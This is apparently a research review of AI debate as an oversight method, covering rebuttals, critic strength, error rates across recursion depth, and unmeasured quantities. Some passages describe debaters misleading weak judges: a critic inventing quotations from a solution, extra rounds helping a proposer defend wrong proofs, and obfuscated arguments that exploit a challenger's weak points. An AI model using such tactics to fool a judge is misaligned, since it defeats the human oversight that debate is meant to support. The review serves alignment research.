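Adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs, where the judge approved more solutions although fewer of them were correct. Another round can therefore help a proposer defend a wrong solution as well as a right one.

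More rounds also mean more text, so the researchers tested whether the proposer could do just as well by thinking longer. They gave it a thinking budget as large as the longest complete debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but longer thinking did better on the formal proofs, where extra computation seems more useful for writing the proof than for arguing about it.

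Strengthening the critic had almost no overall effect. Selecting the best of ten critiques gave about the same accuracy as using an ordinary one, and selecting the best replies also added little. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether critics need training, because the questions may have been too easy, or the selection of solutions too weak, for a better critic to matter. Selection also makes the estimates noisier because they then depend on only a few samples.

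A follow-up comment on the study compares two ways to use additional critiques: averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques, and searching for the single most damaging one. Averaging helped a lot, while searching helped very little except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply. This suggests that much of the judge's error varied from one critique to the next, since averaging can't remove a mistake that recurs every time.

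The researchers repeated the comparison on 30 randomly chosen questions of intermediate difficulty and found similar trends. But the sample is small, and the cost rises quickly with each added turn. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, one question took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500. Another turn, with 20 samples per reply, would take about a million calls and cost roughly $10,000 per question at the same price (own arithmetic).

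### A correct verdict for a wrong reason

One of the programming problems in the study shows how a short debate can hide a mistake that recursion would expose. The task is to calculate how many random steps a walker needs on average to visit every point of a tree. The tree has N arms of M points each, all joined at a centre where the walker starts. The proposed solution used the formula

N × M × (N × M + N − 1),

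which matched the one worked example in the problem but was wrong in general.

This shows up when N = 2 and M = 1, which gives a centre with one point on either side. The formula predicts 6 steps, but the correct average is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes 4 more on average (own arithmetic).

In one critique, the critic tried this case, calculated 6 by mistake and concluded that the formula matched. The judge then gave the wrong solution a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge lowered the solution's chance to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The verdict was correct, and the example does refute the formula, but 4 was also the wrong value.

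In a recursive debate, the proposer could have disputed the critic's claim that the average is 4. The judge would have found the claim false, and the critic might have lost despite being right that the solution was wrong. With only one critique, the debate rewarded the critic for reaching the right conclusion. An experiment that records only the final verdict can therefore overestimate how well the same debaters would do in a deep tree, where every intermediate claim has to survive scrutiny.

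### Debates with and without rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested whether rebuttals help by removing them. In their full debates, one model proposes a solution and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. Both explain their positions over two further rounds, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the version without rebuttals, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first response.

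For the model pairs where debate helped, the full and short versions led to the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. In June 2026, the researchers added mathematics problems in a rewritten account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* The table shows their macro-F1 scores for eight combinations of models and subjects. Macro-F1 combines how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly even if most solutions are correct.

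| Subject | Debater / judge | Full debate | Critic's first response only | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
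| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in four, and the average change was less than half a percentage point (calculated for this report). The largest change was a five-point drop for the weakest judge on mathematics.

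More speeches did lower accuracy when only one side spoke. In all three mathematics rows, judges who heard the proposer defend its solution scored 7 to 11 points lower than those who saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that longer one-sided advice led judges to agree with wrong solutions. Adding an opponent mostly prevented this, but more exchanges with the opponent did not help further.

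Full debate scored higher than full consultancy in seven of the eight rows, but the researchers count only five of these as cases where debate helped. They explain this by saying that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. On the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge often didn't do this checking. Among its correct verdicts, it checked the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold below which judges don't benefit from debate.

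Judges above the threshold still depend heavily on the critic. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge recognised 88% of the relevant cases when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some of this difference may arise because the problems critics get wrong are harder. But if a judge follows the critic this closely, it will largely repeat the critic's errors, and a second speech by the same critic will add little independent information.

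A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy makes judges approve too often. In reply, the researchers calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones. For the larger Qwen models on programming problems, debate still beat consultancy by 14 points. The commenter also argued that a critic who may agree with the proposer acts more like a grader's assistant than an opponent, so the results may not carry over to debates in which each side is rewarded for winning.

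### Why a rebuttal helped in some studies only

The critic's instructions may explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment told the critic to attack every solution and never concede, so a correct solution always faced a wrong or irrelevant critique, which the proposer could then rebut. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a critic that found no flaw could report none, so a rebuttal had less to correct.

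The judge's ability may also matter. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, a critique and a reply brought its accuracy close to the normal judge's with a critique alone. Without the reply, the critic often won by inventing quotations from the solution. The judge in the best-of-n study was similarly limited because it answered in a single word. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason first on the programming problems, this mainly improved accuracy in the format without a critic, so a weak judge can't be the whole explanation.

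The comparison also has a problem, because adding a reply to the solution and critique both lengthens the debate and gives the last word to the proposer instead of the critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had both sides speak at the same time because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker. The larger share of approvals for wrong formal proofs could come from this advantage. Researchers could separate the effect of length from the effect of speaking last by giving the critic another turn after the reply, so that the longer debate also ends with the critic.

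### When longer arguments lead away from the truth

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how additional arguments could reduce accuracy even if nobody tries to mislead a judge. It models two people who argue about a few propositions and sometimes change their minds. The debate has no judge and doesn't split claims, so the model is about rounds.

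Three propositions have eight possible combinations of true and false, and exactly one is the truth. Each debater holds one combination as their view. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out the two combinations in which p is true and q is false. If an argument rules out a debater's view, the debater switches to the remaining combination that changes the fewest of their beliefs.

If the debaters accept only valid arguments, the truth always survives, and every argument either removes false views or changes nothing. The most accurate strategy is then for debaters to start from their own beliefs and argue for conclusions they reject. This keeps removing false views until only the truth is left, however long the debate is.

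The model then adds a probability α that the debaters accept an invalid argument. Such an argument can rule out the truth, and nothing can restore a view once an argument has ruled it out. Further arguments may then lead the debaters away from the truth. In long debates, less argumentative strategies become more accurate than the bold one, because debaters who use them tend to reach a stalemate and stop.

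This happens because there are at most seven false views to remove, while every argument risks removing the truth. If that risk were 5% per argument, the truth would survive 10 arguments 60% of the time and 20 arguments 36% of the time (own arithmetic). A challenger with a 5% selection error catches false claims at the same rates in debates of 10 and 20 levels. But each level of a recursive debate also makes the question smaller, so later levels can be just as useful as the first.

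Handfield and colleagues also studied which strategies debaters would choose. When errors were frequent, most preferred not to debate. This result depends on debaters disliking changing their minds, so it doesn't apply to AI systems rewarded for winning. The model also gives debaters no way to withdraw a mistake. The risk it identifies therefore applies mainly to long debates without error correction, and the size of the effect is weak evidence about debates between language models.

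### Experiments with more than one level

Experiments that go beyond a single claim are rare. The 2020 physics debates produced detailed argument trees, but nobody measured accuracy at different depths. Guan and Hou trained models on shallow trees and didn't compare depths either.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) comes closer because it studies critiques of critiques. One critic assesses an answer, another assesses that critique, and so on. The paper reports that this helped when people assessed critiques by other people or by AI systems. It suggests that each level gives the next one more structure, shifts attention from details to general principles, and turns an absolute judgement into a comparison. Experiments with AI systems in every role led the researchers to call for better and more varied AI critics.

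These levels differ from those in an argument tree. A critique of a critique is another statement about the original answer, so everything below it may still be relevant. In the kind of recursion Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the players drop most of the argument and continue with a smaller claim. A person might find a third-level critique easier to judge even if the debaters are no better at choosing the flawed half of a program. The study also leaves the best number of levels to future research.

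Arcadia Alignment's next steps include protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims. Its current method would be hard to extend to deep trees because it samples many options at each turn, which multiplies the number of calls. A recursive experiment could avoid this by following one path per debate, as the protocol does, and repeating the debate many times.

### Error rates in long chains of steps

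*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured error rates over many steps in tasks without an opponent. The language models had a plan and all the facts they needed, so they only had to carry out simple steps such as looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. Accuracy at each step fell as the task got longer, partly because the models made more mistakes when their record of earlier steps already contained some. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect of earlier mistakes.

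The finding is another reason to doubt that a debater's error rate stays constant over many levels. Mistakes that lead to further mistakes matter little when the first one already loses the debate. Such mistakes are much more harmful if the players can go back, because the challenger must be thinking clearly to notice where the debate went wrong. Developers could reduce the danger by giving each level to a new copy of the debater that sees only the current claim.

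Other researchers have used such isolation to solve a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, one fewer than the number of steps in the million-step program. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers asked a language model for one move at a time and sampled answers for each move until one led by a set number of votes.

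Suppose a model gives the right move 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and its wrong answers on any given move are all the same. If voting on each move stops once an answer leads by three votes, the vote is wrong about once in a million moves, and the whole run succeeds 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four reduces errors to about one in a hundred million moves and raises the success rate to 99% (own arithmetic). An ordinary 20-level debate needs only 20 correct choices, so the same method could make a challenger's random errors negligible.

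These results bear on debate only indirectly. The Hanoi model follows a known procedure, and the current position contains everything it needs to find the next move. A challenger in a debate has to decide which half of another system's argument contains a flaw, and in an obfuscated argument it has no way to tell. The puzzle also has no opponent who could look for positions that the model gets wrong. If the model always gave the same wrong move in even one position on its route, taking more votes would not correct the error.

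Hidden flaws also aren't a problem in a task like this, because a challenger can run the whole computation. Recursion would save the most work on arguments that nobody can write out in full, and the measurements of long chains don't cover those arguments.

### What nobody has measured

No published experiment appears to have increased the number of levels in a recursive debate while keeping the debaters, the judge and the type of question the same. Researchers therefore don't know the selection error ε or the defence error δ for current models, or whether these errors rise or fall towards the bottom of the tree. They also don't know how often a debater would repeat a wrong choice if it faced the same split again.

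Short debates can't easily settle these questions. In a two-level debate, a challenger with a 1% error rate catches 98% of false claims if its mistakes are independent and 99% if they all fall on the same questions. Distinguishing these two cases would take roughly 800 debates. At 20 levels, where the difference is much larger, about 20 debates would be enough (own arithmetic).

The halving game would be a convenient place to start measuring ε. Researchers could run programs of different lengths, insert one error into each record, and note whether the challenger chooses the half that contains it. Since they would know the right choice at every level, they could measure ε separately for large and small claims instead of inferring it from the final verdict. Repeating the same choice with new samples would show how much of the challenger's error is random. Changing which errors the defender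 inserts, and letting it learn from its wins, would show how much worse the challenger does against an opponent that looks for its weak points.

Such a test is harder for arguments in ordinary language because people would first have to agree on which subclaims are false. No one has measured the stability ρ for a representative set of real arguments either, although the reward in prover-estimator debate depends on it at every level. Developers could collect arguments on questions with known answers, ask experts which subclaims the conclusion doesn't need, and calculate ρ for each split. Researchers also haven't measured how often a model trained to win would produce obfuscated arguments.
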